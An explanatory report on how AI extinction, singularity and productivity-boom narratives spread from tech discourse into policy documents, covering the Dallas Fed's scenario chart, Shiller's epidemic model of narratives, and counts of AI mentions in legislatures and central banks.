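# Measuring how AI risk and AI boom narratives spread into policy documents

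## Which AI narratives are tracked, and in which documents?

Three stories about artificial intelligence (AI) that began among technologists, forecasters and investors now recur in official documents. They are that AI may end humanity, that it will overtake human intelligence and change everything very fast, and that it will make economies grow much faster than before. Legislators, ministries and central bank economists repeat, weigh or reject these stories in bills, hearings, national strategies and research notes. Researchers measure how the stories spread by counting words, sorting passages by meaning, looking for borrowed sentences and testing whether one group discusses them before another does. Officials have limited time and text to give to any issue (political scientists call the share it gets "policy attention"), so it matters which stories about AI they give it to.

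One short official article, *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, contains all three stories. It was published on 24 June 2025 by the Dallas Fed, one of the twelve regional banks of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Mark Wynne, a vice president in the bank's research department, and Lillian Derr, a research analyst there, plot US gross domestic product (GDP) per head from 1870 to 2024 and then draw four lines from there to 2050.

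An orange line extends the historical trend. GDP per head has grown by about 1.9 percent a year for a century and a half, through two world wars, the Great Depression, electrification and the computer, and on this view AI is the latest technology to keep that growth going. A green line adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade. Growing at 2.2 percent instead of 1.9 for ten years would make output per head about 3 percent higher. Wynne and Derr describe the gap in 2050 as a few thousand dollars, and Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* puts it at roughly $2,900 a year.

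Wynne and Derr plot two hypothetical AI scenarios. A red line rises steeply to show a "benign" technological singularity, in which machines improve at an ever faster rate until they can produce everything and scarcity ends. A purple line drops to zero to show a scenario in which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence, the machines turn malevolent, and people die out. Wynne and Derr see "little empirical evidence" for putting much weight on either.

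### Is the chart a case of contagion?

In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, Sean Richey, a political scientist at Georgia State University, objects that neither extreme line rests on a model, a regression "or even a spreadsheet". In his view, the Fed has begun to adopt Silicon Valley's metaphors when its job is to test them.

Richey is right about the lines, which Wynne and Derr drew to illustrate a story without computing anything. (GDP per head in a world without people would be undefined, not zero.) Richey's claim that the Fed now believes in the singularity is much weaker. Richey does not mention the sentence in which Wynne and Derr set both extremes aside, and treats two research staff as "the Fed" and as policymakers, although a note under the article states that its views are not the bank's.

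"Contagion" is a claim about where the idea came from, and the article offers some evidence for it. Wynne and Derr attribute the extreme scenarios to "discussions about AI", and they note that extinction is a common theme in science fiction, though scientists in the field take it seriously. But they also say that economists have explored both extremes, and in November 2025 they revised the article to add three links to earlier work.

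Economists had indeed put doom and abundance into one argument before. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, asked what interest rates reveal about expectations of artificial general intelligence, if one accepts the efficient market hypothesis that prices reflect what investors know. They began from a textbook rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future (including for the chance that they will die), g is economic growth, and σ measures how much people want to smooth their spending over time. Extinction risk raises ρ and a boom raises g. Both push the rate up, because people have less reason to save if they expect to die soon or become rich. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1 percent, a rise in growth from 2 to 30 percent lifts the rate from 3 to 31 percent. The 30-year US real rate ended 2022 at 1.6 percent, so either investors expected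 neither extinction nor a boom soon, or they were badly wrong.

This precedent weakens the idea that a central bank copied start-up founders, but it doesn't refute Richey. Chow and colleagues base their notion of advanced AI on Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, all prominent in the debate on AI risk. The idea of the singularity may have reached the Dallas Fed through economists who had picked it up earlier. One article isn't enough to tell which route the idea took, so researchers need many documents and a way to compare them.

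### The three narratives

A narrative, in the economist Robert Shiller's sense, is a story that links causes to consequences, spreads from person to person and can change people's decisions. Each of the three narratives has its own central causal claim.

The extinction narrative is the claim that advanced AI could end humanity or permanently escape human control. Its best-known short form is the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that AI scientists and company heads signed in 2023.

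The singularity narrative is the claim that AI will surpass human intelligence and cause very fast, unpredictable change, good or bad. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, trace it from I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" of 1966, in which AI repeatedly improves itself, through the novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) to the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005). Vinge described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new ...". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* discusses a January 2001 essay in which Kurzweil argued that the economy "wants" to grow faster than 3.5 percent a year, which he said was the speed limit the Federal Reserve had set.

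The boom narrative is the claim that AI will raise productivity and growth well above their past trend. The green line in the Dallas chart, which adds 0.3 points to annual growth, hardly qualifies. That figure is the bottom of a range by Goldman Sachs economists, which has a median of 1.5 points and a top of 3.0. Over ten years, the median would leave output per head about 16 percent above trend, and the top would leave it about a third above. Wynne and Derr give the whole range in their text and write that the median would have a remarkable impact. The boom narrative is therefore in the article's text, but in the chart it appears only in the singularity line.

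Growth forecasts from inside the AI industry are far larger. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects some of them: 10 to 15 percent a year from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; 30 percent and beyond from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner; and, from an Anthropic researcher, advice to expect the economy to double during the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year. The Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, published scenarios by Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) that range from less than half a point of extra growth by 2030 to 15 percent a year. Moll and Imas consider 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and already massive. A study that labels all of these "boom" without recording the growth rate treats a forecast of a good decade the same as a forecast of a new kind of economy.

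The narratives also overlap. The red line in the Dallas Fed's chart shows both a singularity and a boom, and the purple line shows both a singularity and an extinction. But a source can also accept one narrative without another. Moll and Imas believe that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening but judge double-digit growth in that period extremely unlikely, so they accept much of the singularity narrative and reject the strong form of the boom. The safest way to distinguish the narratives is by mechanism (machines outrunning human intelligence, people losing control or their lives, firms producing more per hour), because the size of the predicted change doesn't separate them.

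A study that tracks only extinction, singularity and boom narratives will miss some widespread stories about AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare believers in existential risk and "accelerationists", who want AI unleashed, with critical scholars, who stress harms that AI already causes, such as surveillance, labor exploitation and racial bias. The critical scholars' account fits none of the three narratives. Oldenburg and Papyshev read one manifesto-style text for each group, which is enough to lay out what the groups believe but not to show that any of them has influenced a government. They do write that such stories shape policy debates and that the critical account has informed the European Union's AI Act.

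### Narrative, frame, topic and mention

Studies of AI in politics often slide between four things that the Dallas article keeps conveniently separate.

A mention is one occurrence of a word. "Singularity" occurs twice in the article's body text and "extinction" once. A program that reads only the body text misses the chart labels "Singularity: Benign" and "Singularity: Extinction", where most people saw the two words.

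The topic is what a document is about. Here it is AI and living standards, and the word "productivity" turns up in most paragraphs.

A frame is the choice of which side of an issue to stress. Wynne and Derr frame AI as a source of growth, but another writer could frame it as a danger or as a race between countries. A frame need not contain a story. For example, "AI is a matter of national competitiveness" stresses one side of the issue without describing any cause and effect.

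The Dallas article tells the extinction narrative in one sentence, from machines overtaking people to people dying out, and its authors discount it in the next paragraph. A text can tell a narrative in full without endorsing it. A count of mentions would log the article as a central bank document about human extinction, which is technically correct but badly misrepresents its authors. Studies of what officials believe therefore have to record stance, meaning whether the writer asserts, reports or rejects the narrative, as well as the narrative itself.

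The results can also depend on which part of a document the researcher collects. The abstract in the Federal Reserve's research catalogue says AI could extend longstanding productivity gains or "drastically alter the economy in relatively short order", but doesn't indicate that the authors discount the extremes. A corpus (a defined collection of documents for analysis) of abstracts would therefore make the Dallas Fed seem more excited than a corpus of full texts would.

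### Kinds of policy document

A policy document is an official text, but official texts differ in whose words they hold and in what follows from them.

| Document | Whose words | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Bill | Its sponsors' | None unless it passes, when it binds as law |
| Hearing record | Witnesses' and legislators' | None |
| Consultation responses | Companies', campaigners', citizens' | None; officials may use or ignore them |
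| National strategy | The government's | Announces aims, sometimes with money |
| Agency report | A public body's | Evidence or guidance for later decisions |
| Central bank minutes | The rate-setting committee's | Explain a decision already made |
| Central bank speech | One official's | None |
| Staff article or paper | Individual economists' | None |

The same sentence about extinction therefore means different things in different types of document. In a hearing record, it may show only that a committee invited someone who believes it. In a national strategy, several ministries have usually reviewed it, and any of them could have removed it. In a bill, it shows a reason the sponsors wanted their colleagues to accept, and most bills never pass.

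The last two rows are the most difficult, because their authors work for powerful institutions but speak only for themselves. In a February 2026 speech on AI and monetary policy, Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, reminded the audience that the views were her own (San Francisco Fed, 2026). The Federal Reserve Board attaches a similar notice to its staff papers. One of these, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth appear small so far. The catalogue lists the Dallas article as a "Blog".

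Readers drop these notices almost at once. Rogelberg (2026), in *AI's productivity gains are years away*, reports that Jim Reid, a strategist at Deutsche Bank, pointed to "data" from the Dallas Fed showing three outcomes for AI, including extinction. In China, Huxiu's *达拉斯联储AI预测图引争议* (2026) ("Dallas Fed AI forecast chart stirs controversy") took the purple line as a hint from the bank that AI's extreme risks now belong in macroeconomic risk assessment, which is close to the opposite of what Wynne and Derr wrote. The numbers also vary. Richey and Huxiu both give the modest line as 0.2 points, and Moneywise reports growth rising from 1.9 to 2.1 percent but calls that a boost of 0.3. Because all three retellings contain the same discrepancy, they probably share an origin, perhaps a label on the chart.

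### From tech discourse to official text, and back

Tech discourse is what AI companies, researchers, investors, advocates and commentators on AI say in public. It can reach an official text by several routes, with people passing it on at every step.

The press is one place where both narratives appear. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) moves within a few paragraphs from a gloomy scenario that had gripped investors to an argument the Federal Reserve might soon have to consider. Kevin Warsh, then the nominee to lead the Fed, argued that an AI-driven productivity surge leaves room to cut interest rates. By August, Warsh was chair and had a task force on productivity and jobs. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*, a commentary on the task force, opens with a line from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about standing "in the foothills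 of the singularity".

Outside experts also bring AI narratives into policy institutions. The growth economist Chad Jones presented *AI and Economic Growth* at the San Francisco Fed in September 2025. At the Bank of England, slides by the economist Anton Korinek listed artificial general intelligence, transformative AI and the singularity as concepts that may soon follow. Some experts come from the AI industry itself. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lectured at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) describes his role as partly that of "a translator that goes between many communities".

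Formal channels include testimony to legislators and comments on official drafts. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite Bakiner's study of 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI Act. It found that groups of respondents framed their concerns about AI in distinct and often conflicting ways, and that many disagreed with lawmakers on how AI's characteristics should shape the rules.

Narratives also spread out of policy documents. Clark shared the Dallas chart, the Financial Times cited it, and Reid built a note to Deutsche Bank's clients around it, according to Moneywise. The story may have started among technologists, and it came back to them with a central bank's name attached. A reader who later finds a government paper that mentions the singularity and cites the Dallas Fed could mistake the citation for independent support.

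Researchers split the measurement into four tasks. They count how often documents mention AI, or a term such as "existential risk", and how that changes over time. They classify passages by which narrative, if any, each one tells and whether its writer endorses it. They trace wording or numbers in official texts to earlier sources. Finally, they try to explain changes in official texts by finding out whether tech discourse caused them. This last task is the hardest because a single event, such as the release of a striking new AI model, can prompt both technologists and officials to talk in the same week without either group having listened to the other.

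## How does narrative economics explain the spread of a narrative?

The best-known account of how stories spread comes from Robert Shiller, who argues that narratives spread the way diseases do. People catch a story from someone who is telling it, tell it themselves for a while and then lose interest. Shiller (2017), in *Narrative Economics*, his presidential address to the American Economic Association, urged economists to study popular stories as a possible cause of booms and recessions, and he published a book with the same title in 2019. His subject was the public's spending and hiring decisions, so it is not obvious whether the idea also explains how stories travel from technologists to officials and into government documents.

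Shiller's definition is looser than the cause-and-consequence version above. It includes any simple story, even a joke or urban legend, or easily expressed explanation that many people want to bring up because it stirs others' emotions or seems to serve their own interests. The wording changes from one telling to the next, but successful versions keep what Shiller calls a "core contagious element".

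### The epidemic model

Shiller borrows a model of infectious disease that Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927. It divides a population into S, the share who have not heard the narrative, I, the share who are telling it, and R, the share who have stopped. Three equations describe how the shares change:

dS/dt = −cSI

dI/dt = cSI − rI

dR/dt = rI

The contagion rate c is how fast a teller would pass the story on if nobody else had heard it, and the removal rate r is how fast tellers stop telling it. S and I are multiplied because the story passes only when a teller (I) meets someone who hasn't heard it (S). If people mix at random, these meetings become more frequent as either group grows.

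Suppose that c is 0.5 a week, r is 0.25 a week, and 100 people in a population of 100,000 are telling the story. A teller continues for four weeks on average (1/r) and at first converts one person every two weeks, so each early teller passes the story to an average of two people, which is the reproduction number (c/r). In the first week, about 50 people start telling the story and 25 stop. At that pace, the number of tellers doubles in a little under three weeks.

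Growth slows as tellers meet more people who already know the story. The second equation is equivalent to dI/dt = I(cS − r), so the number of tellers stops rising when S falls to r/c, which is one half here. That happens after about 27 weeks, when 1 − (1 + ln 2)/2, or about 15 percent of the population, are telling the story. From then on, each teller converts fewer than one other person on average before stopping, so the narrative dies out even though c and r never change. The share z who eventually hear it solves z = 1 − e^(−2z), which gives about 80 percent, and some 20,000 people never hear it.

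How far a story spreads depends on the ratio of its contagion rate, c, to its recovery rate, r, while their absolute size affects only how fast it spreads. If both double, the story follows the same curve in half the time. A story could therefore reach 95 percent of people within days or over decades. To reach half the population, it needs a ratio of only about 1.4. In Shiller's own example, with 100 people and a ratio of 10, almost everyone hears it. He concludes that an idea's long-run impact is evidence of the c/r it had when it first spread, not of its correctness. A small rise in c can also start an epidemic that nobody notices until long afterward, when its cause is hard to find.

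Other researchers have changed the model to better fit how ideas spread. Daley and Kendall proposed in the 1960s that people stop telling a story when they meet others who already know it, because it is no longer news. One variant lets people who have stopped become receptive again, so the story never quite disappears. Others replace random mixing with a network of contacts. In slides hosted by the London School of Economics (LSE, 2019), Shiller adds that a narrative's contagion rate depends on which other narratives are circulating.

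None of these versions explains why one story has a high c and another a low one. The Cato Institute's reviewer of the 2019 book sums up the state of knowledge as "we don't know". If researchers can estimate c only from a narrative's past curve, they can't use c to explain that curve. Shiller accepts much of this. He compares forecasting a narrative to forecasting which films will succeed, which Hollywood has never done reliably.

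### What word counts show

Shiller's main example is the Laffer curve, the idea that above some tax rate the government would collect more by taxing less. He picked it because the name refers almost entirely to one story. Arthur Laffer supposedly drew the curve on a napkin in 1974, at a dinner with Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld, though he later said he couldn't remember the dinner. The curve drew little attention until 1978, when Jude Wanniski, a journalist who had been there, published an account.

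Shiller counted how often the phrase appeared each year in a newspaper database and in Google's collection of digitized books. Newspaper use jumped from 1977 to 1978, peaked in 1981 and fell for many years. Book use rose until 1983 and declined more slowly. Both lines look roughly like the curve for tellers in the model, though newspaper use picked up again after 2000.

This is weak evidence for contagion. Ronald Reagan won the presidency in 1980 promising tax cuts, and newspapers would have written about the theory behind the cuts whether or not readers were passing the story on. Shiller himself links the phrase's popularity to Reagan's election. He also chose a story he already knew had gone viral. A fair test would include stories that seemed as likely to spread in 1978 but didn't.

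Word counts can also mislead when vocabulary changes. Newspapers used the phrase "Great Depression" far more in 2009 than in the 1930s, when the name had not yet settled and people used other words, such as "breadline". Counting the phrase therefore understates how interested people were in the Depression while they were living through it. The same problem affects AI narratives, since a writer can describe human extinction by machines without using any standard term for it.

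The closest fit Shiller reports is for internet jokes. In 2011, Christian Bauckhage found that the version of the epidemic model in which people become receptive again fit search data reasonably well for memes such as the "O RLY?" owl. Shiller suspects that the jokes fit because they are nonsense, and so rise and fall independently of other ideas. If he is right, AI narratives should fit much worse, because every new AI model and every speech by a company head gives people another reason to repeat them.

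### Machines that replace people

The longest-running narrative Shiller studies is the fear that machines will take people's work. His 2019 book devotes two chapters to it, and the extract in Bloomberg Businessweek (2019) begins with Aristotle imagining shuttles that weave by themselves. Shiller (2019) traces how the words used for this fear changed over time in *Narratives about Technology-Induced Job Degradations Then and Now*.

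According to Shiller, a narrative fades once people forget it faster than they spread it, and later returns in a mutated form. Narratives about machines have returned several times. "Automaton" caught on after 1769, when Wolfgang von Kempelen built a chess-playing machine that beat Napoleon and Benjamin Franklin with the help of a human player hidden inside. English workers rioted against machinery in 1811, and in 1821 the economist David Ricardo added a chapter to his textbook admitting that machines could "render the population redundant". "Technological unemployment" spread in the 1920s and 1930s, and "automation" in the 1960s, when George Terborgh wrote a book that attacked the alarm as hysteria. The economist Robert Theobald, who called for a guaranteed income, was briefly more prominent than Kenneth Arrow and Paul Samuelson in the 1960s but is now almost forgotten. Prospect magazine's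 reviewer noted that the latest form of the narrative centers on AI.

The extinction narrative appears in this history too. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot". Shiller points out that the play does not mention the possibility that robots might put people out of work. Instead, the robots rise up and kill almost all humans. Stories about machines taking jobs have therefore circulated alongside stories about machines killing everyone for a century, and a count of the word "robot" would combine them.

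The economy may have driven some of these waves, at least in part, rather than the other way round. According to the Bloomberg Businessweek extract, the fear of machines was particularly contagious in depressions, when many people were out of work.

Shiller applied the theory to AI in a *New York Times* essay in June 2026. *Nobel laureate economist warns AI jobs apocalypse fears could become a self-fulfilling prophesy* (Roytburg, 2026) describes his argument that people who expect to lose their jobs spend less, so a false fear can help cause a real slump. Journalists blamed a downturn in 1957–58 on factory machines and called it the "Automation Recession", but later accounts treated it as an ordinary dip. In March 2026, 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 percent a year before, although the Yale Budget Lab had found no significant change in the mix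 of occupations most exposed to AI.

A narrative epidemic would shift beliefs while the job figures stayed still. But Shiller also complains that the fear comes from the leaders of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft predicted an even shorter timeline for most white-collar work. Both later retreated from these timelines. When millions of people hear the same executive, the story spreads more like a broadcast than a rumor, and the basic model does not account for broadcasts.

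### Does the model fit official texts?

People who draft official documents do not mix at random. Someone writing a national AI strategy reads other countries' strategies, hears from a few advisers and talks to colleagues in a handful of ministries. One well-connected adviser may influence the strategy more than thousands of newspaper readers. A network version of the model can allow for this, but the predicted spread then depends on who talks to whom, which outsiders rarely know.

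Clearance also removes some of what officials write. Suppose five offices must approve a draft, and each keeps a sentence about extinction with probability 0.8. The sentence survives all five about a third of the time. If officials picked up the narrative only from one another's finished documents, the contagion rate in the worked example would fall from 0.5 to about 0.16. That is below the removal rate of 0.25, so the narrative would die out inside government while it was still spreading outside. It would reappear only when drafters heard it elsewhere.

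Official wording lasts longer than talk, however. A phrase in a law stays there until legislators amend it, and later documents quote it. If the removal rate for official wording is only 0.05 a week, the reproduction number becomes 3.3 and about 96 percent of offices eventually adopt the phrase, although its use at first grows less than half as fast as the public epidemic. These probabilities and rates are invented to illustrate how a narrative could enter official texts more slowly than public talk and still end up more widespread there.

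Bartholomew argued in 1982 that people who stop passing on an idea have not necessarily forgotten it. This difference is large for laws and strategies. The people telling the story in the model correspond to the share of newly written documents that contain it, while laws still in force are closer to a record of everyone who has ever told it. The number of laws containing the story will therefore rarely fall, even if no official has repeated it for years.

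Contagion predicts that new uses depend on earlier uses. The table shows how far some common patterns in dated documents support it.

| Pattern | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Offices in close contact with earlier users adopt the narrative sooner than similar offices without such contact | Strong support for contagion |
| The share of new documents telling the story starts small and doubles at a steady rate | Some support |
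| Use falls while AI itself stays in the news | Some support, since the story may have run out of new tellers |
| Unconnected offices adopt it in the same month, and fewer do so each month afterwards | Evidence against; an outside event or a single loud source is likelier |
| Use jumps whenever governments publish budgets or strategies | Evidence against; the calendar explains it |
| The running total of documents follows an S-shape | Almost nothing |

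An S-shaped cumulative count of documents is weak evidence that a narrative spread from person to person, because any burst of documents that builds up and dies away produces that shape. Officials who never spoke to each other could produce the same curve if each adopted the narrative on reaching a personal threshold of conviction and most thresholds lay near the middle of the range. A hump in the yearly count is hardly better evidence, since public interest in almost any event rises and falls. The order in which offices adopt a narrative is more informative than the shape of the curve, but researchers can use it only if they know who was in contact with whom.

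### Do narratives change decisions?

Shiller conceded that he knew of no controlled experiment showing that narratives cause economic fluctuations, and that he could not rule out that the fluctuations cause the narratives. He answered in 2017 by citing experiments in marketing, education, health and charitable giving in which people responded strongly to stories.

Some later evidence is closer to economic behavior. *Identifying economic narratives in large text corpora* (Schmidt, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments by Andre and co-authors in which exposing randomly chosen people to media narratives about inflation changed their beliefs. In his 2026 essay, Shiller cites a paper on one of President Roosevelt's 1935 radio talks, after which spending rose in cities with more radio exposure. Shiller, William Goetzmann and Dasol Kim had also found that investors thought a stock market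 crash was more likely if an earthquake had struck within 30 miles of them in the previous 30 days. An earthquake gives investors almost no information about share prices, so fear or talk must explain the effect. Investors' beliefs can't cause earthquakes, which rules out reverse causation, but the finding doesn't show whether the cause was a spreading story or a frightened mood.

All of this concerns households and investors, and even there narratives seem to have an effect only some of the time. In 2023 Schmidt and co-authors used an index of German news coverage of inflation and found that the intensity of coverage significantly affected expectations and the real economy only when inflation was already high. On the separate question of forecasting, Shiller himself wrote that journalists who based bold forecasts on narratives were often wrong, and he thought this had helped give the field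 its poor reputation.

The evidence closest to policymaking comes from the Federal Reserve. Kaminski, Macaulay and Song (2026), in *Monetary Policy Narratives and the Transmission of Monetary Policy*, studied 531 records from 1967 to 2011 of the committee that sets US interest rates. They used a language model to extract 54,930 causal claims, such as that monetary policy affects inflation, and mapped each month's claims as a network. They then removed the part that Fed staff forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation could predict. The remainder was meant to capture the reasoning behind decisions that the state of the economy did not explain.

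The networks for months with unexpectedly high interest rates differed from those for months with unexpectedly low ones, and the difference was larger than in 99.86 percent of random splits of the same months. When the researchers grouped the months by similarity, they found three recurring types of reasoning, which they named the inflation narrative (what drives prices up, and policy as a response), the finance narrative (credit, deposits and bank regulation) and the textbook narrative (the trade-off between inflation and output).

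Kaminski and colleagues then traced what followed an unexpected rise of one percentage point in interest rates under each narrative. Under the inflation narrative, inflation began to fall after about a year and industrial production did not contract significantly. Under the finance narrative, production fell more persistently than under the other two, while inflation at first rose. Inflation also rose under the textbook narrative, and it stayed significantly above zero for 11 months, compared with 4 under the finance narrative. Inflation and output did not cleanly fall together under any of the three narratives, as standard theory predicts they would.

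These results support the view that the reasons policymakers give are worth measuring, but they do not show that the narratives caused the different outcomes, because narratives were not randomly assigned to months. Committee members who talked about credit may have known something about the banks that the staff forecasts left out, and the banks' troubles could have produced both the talk and the fall in output. Kaminski and colleagues leave the cause open. They did check that each type of reasoning occurred in both booms and recessions, and alongside rate surprises of different sizes and directions, so the type of reasoning is not just a proxy for the state of the economy or the rate surprise.

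The study also does not address contagion. The Fed releases transcripts after five years, so the public could not have picked up a narrative from them at the time, and the researchers did not test whether members picked it up from one another. The links record that one thing affects another, but not whether it raises or lowers it, so the belief that higher rates lower inflation looks the same as the belief that they raise it. For AI that would be a serious loss, because a boom narrative and a collapse narrative could both be recorded as "AI affects output".

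### What counts as one narrative?

Measuring a narrative's contagion first requires defining what counts as a narrative. A personal blog post, *Shiller’s Narratives* (2020), criticizes Shiller's definition for including explanations, beliefs and descriptions, so that almost any concept would count. Schmidt and colleagues object that terms such as "moral" and "interpretation" are hard to turn into consistent rules for coding a text.

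One reply is to define a narrative more narrowly. Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler treat it as a diagram of causes and effects, the idea behind the Federal Reserve networks. Schmidt and colleagues require a causal link between two distinct events, so "the Fed raised rates, which caused turmoil on Wall Street" qualifies and "high prices" does not. Even so, their three trained annotators, working from a detailed codebook, extracted notably different narratives from the same newspaper articles. A clearer definition reduces the disagreement but doesn't remove it, and how a program should handle that disagreement is a separate problem.

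Political scientists Michael Jones and Mark McBeth set out another approach, the Narrative Policy Framework, in 2010, years before Shiller's address. It is a way to study the stories that groups tell in policy disputes. Its users look for a setting, characters (usually heroes, villains and victims), a plot that connects them, and a moral, which is normally the policy the teller wants. At a minimum, a policy narrative needs a character and a position on a policy. Users also study strategy, such as how a group losing an argument tries to draw more people into it.

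Shiller's 2026 essay is easy to code in these terms. American workers and consumers are the victims, the company heads who predict mass unemployment are the villains, and Roosevelt is the hero. In the plot, frightening forecasts reduce spending and cause a recession, and the moral is that Silicon Valley's leaders should stop making such forecasts. In the epidemic model, the same essay would be either one more telling of a story or an attempt to lower another story's contagion rate. Unlike the framework, the epidemic model predicts how a story spreads over time, but it doesn't include the motives and roles that would help explain why anyone tells it.

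The framework also suggests why some AI narratives might pass through clearance more easily than others. The doom line in the Dallas Fed's chart has a villain (the machines) and victims (everyone), but Wynne and Derr attach no policy to it, so it gives an official nothing to recommend. An extinction story that includes a demand to test AI models before release gives a ministry a policy to adopt. A researcher could check this by comparing how often stories with and without a policy carry over from consultation responses into final texts.

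## What do counts of AI mentions in policy documents show?

The simplest way to measure how far AI has entered official texts is to count the texts that mention it. Most such counts have risen steeply since 2016, which is good evidence that officials spend more time on AI than they used to. Finer conclusions are harder to draw because each total depends on which documents the researchers searched, which words they looked for and what they counted as one item.

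### The AI Index series

The broadest counts come from the AI Index, a yearly report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counts mentions of "artificial intelligence" in the legislative proceedings of 73 countries, plus Hong Kong and Macao. Mentions rose 21.3 percent, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, and have grown more than ninefold since 2016. Legislators in 57 of the 75 places mentioned AI at least once in 2024.

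This series counts each session that mentions AI as one "mention", even if the phrase comes up 200 times. This keeps a single long debate from dominating the total, but it also hides changes in how often AI comes up within a session. For example, in a parliament with 100 sessions a year, members might mention AI twice in each of 60 sessions one year and ten times in each of 80 sessions the next. The session count would rise by a third, while the number of times anyone says the phrase would rise from 120 to 800. Once AI comes up in every session, the count can't rise any further.

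The unit also affects the ranking of countries. Spain had 314 mentions in 2024, a sixth of the world total, followed by Ireland with 145 and Australia with 123. Spanish legislators may talk about AI more than any others, but a parliament also gets a higher count if it publishes every committee meeting as a separate record rather than a whole day's business together. Comparing one country with itself over time is safer, as long as it keeps its records in the same way.

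Even that comparison works only within one edition. Stanford HAI changed its tracking method slightly for the 2025 report and warned that totals differ from earlier ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has no series of mentions. It counts laws that G20 countries, a group of large economies, have enacted, using data from a tracker called Digital Policy Alert, and warns that its method has changed again. The two editions give these totals for the same countries:

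| Country | AI laws passed 2016–24 (2025 edition) | AI laws passed 2016–25 (2026 edition) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 |
| Russia | 20 | 5 |
| South Korea | 13 | 17 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 |
| China | 4 | 1 |

A running total of laws passed can't fall when a year is added, so the drops in four of these six rows reflect only a change in definition. Japan's rise is also suspicious, because it would mean that Japan passed six of the 11 AI laws passed across the whole G20 in 2025. Comparing those 11 laws with the last figure in the 2025 edition (40 laws in 2024, across 114 countries) would wrongly suggest that lawmaking had collapsed.

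The same test gives a better result for laws passed by US states. The state totals add up to 265 on the 2025 edition's map and 416 on the 2026 map. The increase of 151 nearly matches the 150 laws that Stanford HAI reports for 2025, and no state's total falls. The state series (49 laws in 2023, 131 in 2024 and 150 in 2025) therefore seems to count laws the same way throughout, and it is the safest of the Index's legislative series for comparisons over time.

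Liquidnet, a trading firm that analyzes central banks' communications, counted mentions of AI at 16 central banks and found that they peaked at 1,020 in 2019. That figure isn't comparable with the 1,889 for legislatures, which counts sessions rather than individual mentions. The 2019 peak also doesn't show that central bankers lost interest in AI, because the data ended in 2020, when the pandemic gave them much else to discuss.

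### What the collections leave out

Some researchers search an archive of everything an institution published for mentions of AI, while others collect only documents about AI. The second kind of collection is easier to read, but it can't show AI's share of official attention because it leaves out documents on other subjects.

The largest archive for central banks belongs to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves them. *Mapping the Space of Central Bankers' Ideas* (Park, Perez-Cruz and Shin, 2025) used 19,742 of its speeches, given by almost 1,000 officials from over 100 central banks between 1997 and 2025. The Loop's *Introducing 'central bank talk'* gives the archive's size as more than 18,000 speeches from 118 banks up to 2023, and *What Do Central Bankers Talk About?* (Feldkircher, Korab and Teliha, 2025) gives over 20,000. The archive contains only speeches, so it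 omits minutes, staff papers and articles such as the Dallas Fed's, which includes the chart with the extinction line.

The AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA) contains only documents that human screeners judge to be about AI. According to *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024), a document must "directly and substantively" address AI. Screeners accept texts on machine learning or algorithmic decisions even if the phrase "artificial intelligence" never appears. They reject documents that mention AI only in passing or only in the "findings of Congress", the opening passages in which a bill's sponsors explain why they think the bill is needed.

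These rules suit a lawyer who wants to know what AI companies must do, but they work badly for tracking narratives. Annotators tag only the operative text, meaning the parts with practical effect, while sponsors are most likely to write about human extinction or a productivity boom in the findings. If a bill's findings warn that AI could end humanity and its main clauses order a department to test AI models, annotators would tag the testing but not the warning. The warning would still be in AGORA's stored copy, though, and annotators flag non-operative passages, so a researcher could extract those passages and read them for narratives.

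AGORA's coverage is also uneven. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, its staff aim to include all US federal laws and regulations proposed or enacted since 2020, but collect state and foreign documents ad hoc. They leave out general laws that also apply to AI, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964. According to CSET, the Georgetown University center behind AGORA, the archive held several hundred documents when it opened in July 2024, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have since sorted more than 1,000 by the risks they cover. That growth includes both new laws and older ones the staff had not reached before, so it is a poor measure of the pace of lawmaking.

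The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the international organization of national parliaments, tracks inquiries, working groups and seminars on AI as well as laws. Its *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025) covered 68 countries by 25 May 2026, with information from the parliaments themselves. The entries are written in prose and vary widely. Brazil's lists more than 40 AI bills under discussion, while Algeria's describes an amended cybercrime law, a draft bill in preparation and a seminar, but a count of countries treats the two alike. A country's absence means only that the IPU has not recorded any action there, and a rise in the total may mean only that its staff have looked in more places. The tracker is more useful for finding debates that a keyword search of laws would miss.

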